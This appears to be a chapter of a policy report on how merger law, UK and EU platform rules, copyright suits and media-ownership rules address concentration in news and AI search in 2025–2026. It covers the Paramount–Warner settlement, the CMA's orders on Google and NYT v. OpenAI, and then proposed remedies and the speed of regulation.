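Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, bans purchases that may substantially reduce competition. Both the federal government and the states can sue to enforce it. In June 2026 the Justice Department cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and published a long statement in its favour. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ's Statement on Paramount Deal 'Shameless'* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused federal officials of "just picking winners and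 losers" and pointed out that the Ellisons, who control Paramount, are close to President Trump.

California Attorney General Bonta and eleven other attorneys general sued on 13 July to block the merger of Warner Bros. and Paramount. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026) lists the markets they thought the deal would harm: films in wide release, likely blockbusters and basic cable channels. News was not among them, although the deal would put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Merger cases usually need evidence about customers and prices, and it is much easier to prove that a cable company would pay more for channels than that viewers would get less reporting on a corrupt minister.

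A federal court halted the merger within a week, according to the California Attorney General's *Quiet on the Set! Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical, Early Win* (2026). The companies then agreed to wait until June 2027 or a ruling. That gave the states leverage, because Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders $7 million for each day the deal remained open after 30 September. Waiting until 1 June would have cost

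243 days × $7 million = $1.7 billion

The states and Paramount settled on 21 September. Grantham-Philips and Sisak (2026), in *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger*, report that Paramount must spend an extra $1.5 billion on American film production over five years, release at least 30 films a year, and negotiate the two companies' cable channels separately. It must also create a board to monitor editorial independence at CBS and CNN. Connecticut's attorney general had wanted Paramount to sell both news organisations. The merger closed on 6 October. Experts cited in Law360's *Paramount, State AGs Chose Certainty Over Merger Trial Risk* thought politics and the risk of losing in court had both encouraged the settlement.

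Courts can stop a merger quickly if someone asks them to. But the states got far more for film workers than for journalism, and a monitoring board still leaves both newsrooms with the same owner. None of the markets the states listed covered the merger's measured effect on news concentration, a rise of about 10%.

A later government could still try to undo a completed merger. In 1949 the American government sued over shares in General Motors that the chemical company du Pont had bought about 30 years earlier. It won in the Supreme Court in 1957, and du Pont had to sell the shares. But more recently, the Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor by then.

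### Britain's rules for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act against a powerful technology company without waiting for a merger. Since January 2025 it has been able to give such a company "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then set rules for it, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking them. It gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025.

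The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out an order of 3 June 2026 that requires Google to let publishers withhold their articles from its AI search features and from other AI products, such as Gemini. The order covers both training on articles and consulting them to write an answer. Google may not lower a publisher's ordinary search ranking for withholding articles. It must also give publishers figures on how people engage with their work in AI search and take reasonable steps to credit them accurately.

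Most of these duties were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, with controls for individual pages to follow in March 2027. But Google announced an opt-out on the day of the order and said it would extend the opt-out worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). That would give publishers in other countries an opt-out that their own regulators had not ordered.

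Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for search and for AI, so that they could block one and allow the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the new controls but cost more, because Google would need a second crawler that covered the whole web. It also decided not to require an independent audit at the outset. Google will report on its own compliance, every six months at first, though the CMA can demand evidence or commission an outside report.

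The opt-out may not give publishers much power. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that publishers who stay in let Google answer readers who might have visited their sites, while those who leave may disappear from the part of the page that people see first. The CMA plans to track how many publishers use the controls, but low use will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that publishers are content or that they would lose too much by leaving.

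Another order, from 17 June, deals more directly with control. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. Google would probably break this rule if it demoted every newspaper that reported on the minister's road contract. The CMA has also proposed a screen where people would choose their search service from 12 options. These could include AI assistants (Rijo, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, 2026). In late October the CMA was still analysing responses to the proposal.

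These orders apply only to Google. If ChatGPT left out the minister's story, the CMA would have to designate OpenAI before it could impose similar orders on it. Designating Google took about nine months.

### The European Union and AI search

The EU's Digital Markets Act also sets rules for the largest platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search had broken these rules by favouring Alphabet's own services, such as flight search, over others. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the breach had lasted 28 months and that the fine was about €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover. The finding did not cover AI Overviews.

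An order from a week earlier may matter more for the news. It requires Google to share search data with competitors, including AI chatbots. These competitors will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. This should make it easier to build a rival assistant that searches well. But if rivals learn what to show from Google's data, they may choose much the same outlets.

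The Commission opened a separate competition investigation into AI Overviews in December 2025 to examine whether Google uses publishers' work on unfair terms. In July 2026 it asked publishers whether they would use the new opt-out and gave them until 28 August to reply. It also asked about Google's decision in May to merge AI Overviews with AI Mode, which changed the product while the investigation was under way.

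### Copyright cases

Copyright law applies to more AI companies than any of these competition rules, because a publisher can sue any company that copies its articles without permission. Courts can award damages and forbid further copying. In the United States, most cases depend on "fair use", which permits some copying. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it replaces the original in the market.

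*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein let the case go forward in March 2025. On 4 September 2026 the two companies and a group of five news organisations asked him to settle the main questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers counted 10.8 million copied articles, while OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs. Both figures could be right, because the publishers counted articles that went into the models and OpenAI counted copies in the models' output.

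American law normally sets a minimum of $750 in damages for each registered work when the owner chooses that form of compensation. If the court treated every article as a separate work, which is far from certain, the minimum would be

10.8 million × $750 = $8.1 billion

The federal government supports OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

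Courts have disagreed in other cases. In February 2025 a judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used Thomson Reuters's material to train a competing legal research tool. That June, another judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its library of pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after that ruling, a third judge ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had too little evidence. The judge added that writers might often win by showing "market dilution", where large amounts of AI text reduce demand for their work. Several briefs on OpenAI's side argue against this idea.

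Neither outcome in the *Times* case would make an assistant tell voters about the minister, because copyright protects wording, not facts. A win for the publishers could make training more expensive, which large AI companies can afford more easily than small ones. Most licence money also already goes to large publishers. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) points out that a win for OpenAI could make it harder for publishers to charge for their work. Either result could therefore increase concentration, among AI companies or among the publishers that survive.

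### Why ownership rules miss AI assistants

Legislators wrote most media-ownership rules for broadcasting licences and newspaper circulation. In 2004 the US Congress capped at 39% the share of households that one owner's television stations may reach, with a formula that counts some stations at half. In Britain, a company with 20% of national newspaper circulation may not own more than 20% of an ITV licence holder. German law presumes that a broadcaster with 30% of television viewing has too much influence over public opinion.

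An AI assistant needs no broadcasting licence and has no circulation or viewing figures. Its developer can become the main source of news for half the country without buying another company, so it may never face a merger review. A newspaper that relies on the developer's model still counts as independent, because the developer hasn't bought it. Prat's attention share would measure assistants and television channels on the same scale, but someone would have to collect the data. Legislators would also have to decide what to do about a company that passed the limit because people liked its product.

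Ownership rules do not always deter companies they clearly cover. The largest and third-largest American owners of television stations have tried to merge into a group that would reach 80% of households. Thirteen attorneys general from both parties have sued to stop them, and the California Attorney General argues that the merger would affect how Americans get their news. Journalism is therefore more central to this case than it was to the Paramount lawsuit.

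### The European Media Freedom Act

Most of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. It deals with more of the ways to control the news than ordinary ownership law does:

| Article | What it requires | Who has to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | No interference in editorial decisions, and protection for sources | Governments |
| 5 | Open appointments and stable funding for public media | Governments |
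| 6 | Publication of owners' names | News outlets |
| 18 | Reasons and a chance to reply before removing or restricting an outlet's content | Very large online platforms |
| 20 | Freedom to change default settings for television and radio services, from May 2027 | Makers of devices and interfaces |
| 22 | Assessment of how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence | National authorities |
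| 25 | Public, non-discriminatory criteria for state advertising | Governments |

Article 22 requires a regulator to ask the question missing from the Paramount complaint and to consider the owners' other business interests, which could include AI. But the regulator can still act only when there is a merger.

The Act does much less about newsrooms' dependence on AI suppliers, which the legal scholar Max van Drunen has analysed as a media freedom problem. It mainly places duties on governments, outlets and distributors, not on the company whose model summarises an audit for a reporter. Other EU laws fill some of the gap. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to businesses that build on them. The Data Act makes it easier to change cloud provider and bans switching charges from January 2027, though those charges are only part of a newsroom's cost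 of leaving.

To use Article 18, an outlet declares to a platform that it is editorially independent, follows recognised editorial standards and does not publish AI-generated material without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must normally give the outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before it removes or restricts content for breaking its terms. Charis Papaevangelou and van Drunen argue that this may entrench the platforms' power. The platform decides whether to accept the declaration and can still remove the content after reading the reply.

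Even so, 24 hours' notice is better than none for an outlet with an urgent story. The more serious weakness is that Article 18 covers platforms but not search engines. It is also hard to apply to an assistant's answer, because an assistant that never mentions a newspaper's report has not taken anything down.

### Proposed remedies and what they would block

Regular citation audits would expose assistants that rely on too few outlets. Regulators could require companies to publish how often their assistants cite each outlet, by country and language, so that researchers no longer had to rely on commercial data collected with undisclosed questions. These audits would be cheap, but they would not catch an assistant that left facts out of its answers.

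Publishing system prompts would expose hidden instructions like Grok's if someone outside the company checked that the published prompt was the one in use. It would not expose a slant that came from training.

Researchers need more access to companies' internal data to find that kind of slant, or answers that differ between groups of users. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request such data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The Act can cover an assistant only if regulators class the assistant as one of these services. Researchers could then compare the answers people received in the minister's district with those received elsewhere. Companies would have to remove personal details first, because people tell assistants things they would not post publicly.

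A rule requiring separate ownership would stop one person from controlling both a leading assistant and a major news outlet. United States regulators adopted a similar rule in 1975, banning new combinations of a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same city. They repealed it in 2017, and the Supreme Court allowed the repeal in 2021. A new rule could hurt newspapers that lose money, since a rich owner from the technology industry may be the only person willing to cover their losses.

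Public money could replace income that newspapers lose to AI. At the $80,000 per reporter assumed for the imaginary regional newspaper, 10,000 reporters would cost $800 million a year. But governments can take the money away. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved for public broadcasting. Politicians would have less leverage if funding were committed for many years at a time, or if readers decided which outlets received it.

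Publicly run models could reduce newsrooms' dependence on a few companies. Swiss universities released one, Apertus, in September 2025, with open weights and training data. A newspaper could run it on its own computers and analyse a leaked audit without sending the file to anyone. But a public model will do little for voters unless it is good enough that they choose to use it. Open weights are an important safeguard because others could keep running an old copy if a government altered the official one.

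### When regulators become the gatekeepers

A government that can correct an assistant's answers can also use that power to protect itself. China's registration rules are the clearest example, but officials can also use less obvious tools. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over a CBS interview. Later that month, federal regulators approved its takeover by Skydance, which had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. Paramount said the payment was unrelated to the takeover, but a company waiting for approval has good reason not to anger the officials who grant it.

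The CNN deal raised similar worries. Grantham-Philips and Sisak report that the Justice Department supported the network's sale to a family close to the president, and that a few months later the administration barred CNN from the White House over its coverage.

Supporters of regulation can reply that officials can enforce many remedies, such as opt-outs, data-sharing orders and limits on ownership, without judging whether a story is fair. Rules on "objective" ranking or political neutrality are riskier because someone has to decide what those words mean. Independent regulators and courts can help, though Orbán's government showed that a ruling party can fill a media regulator with its own nominees.

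Governments can influence AI companies even without new laws, through contracts, tariffs or private phone calls. Remedies that create more independent assistants make such influence harder, so they can weaken both the companies and the government.

American courts may also limit what officials can do. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feed as protected speech. If courts extend this protection to AI assistants, a president could not simply order the assistants to praise the government. But legislators might find it hard to make an assistant include news that its developer wanted to hide.

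### How fast remedies arrive

| Remedy | Start | Position in late 2026 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary halt to the Paramount merger | Lawsuit, 13 July 2026 | Court order on 20 July; merger closed on 6 October | 1 week |
| UK publisher controls | Google designated, 10 October 2025 | Main duties due on 3 December 2026 | 14 months |
| EU action against Google for favouring its own services | Breach began in March 2024 | Decision on 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
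| EU investigation of Google's use of publishers' work in AI | December 2025 | Commission still assessing the opt-out in early September | 9 months without a decision |
| *New York Times* v. OpenAI | December 2023 | Summary judgment ruling still awaited on 2 November | 34 months without a ruling |

Google has made a major change to search about once a year. It launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, opened AI Mode to all American users in May 2025 and merged the two in May 2026. The British controls took more than a year to arrive, not counting the nine months the CMA spent deciding whether to designate Google. The *Times* filed its lawsuit before any of these products launched.

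The comparison slightly overstates how slow the law is, because companies sometimes act before they have to. Google offered its opt-out six months before the British deadline. Courts can also issue temporary orders quickly, as in Paramount's case, but they can only pause a change that somebody has noticed and challenged.

How a rule is worded can matter as much as how quickly it is made. The CMA wrote its order to cover generative AI in search, including features that Google has not yet released, so it still covers AI Overviews and AI Mode after Google merged them. The EU's July decision covered nine specific services, and the Commission needs a separate case for AI Overviews.
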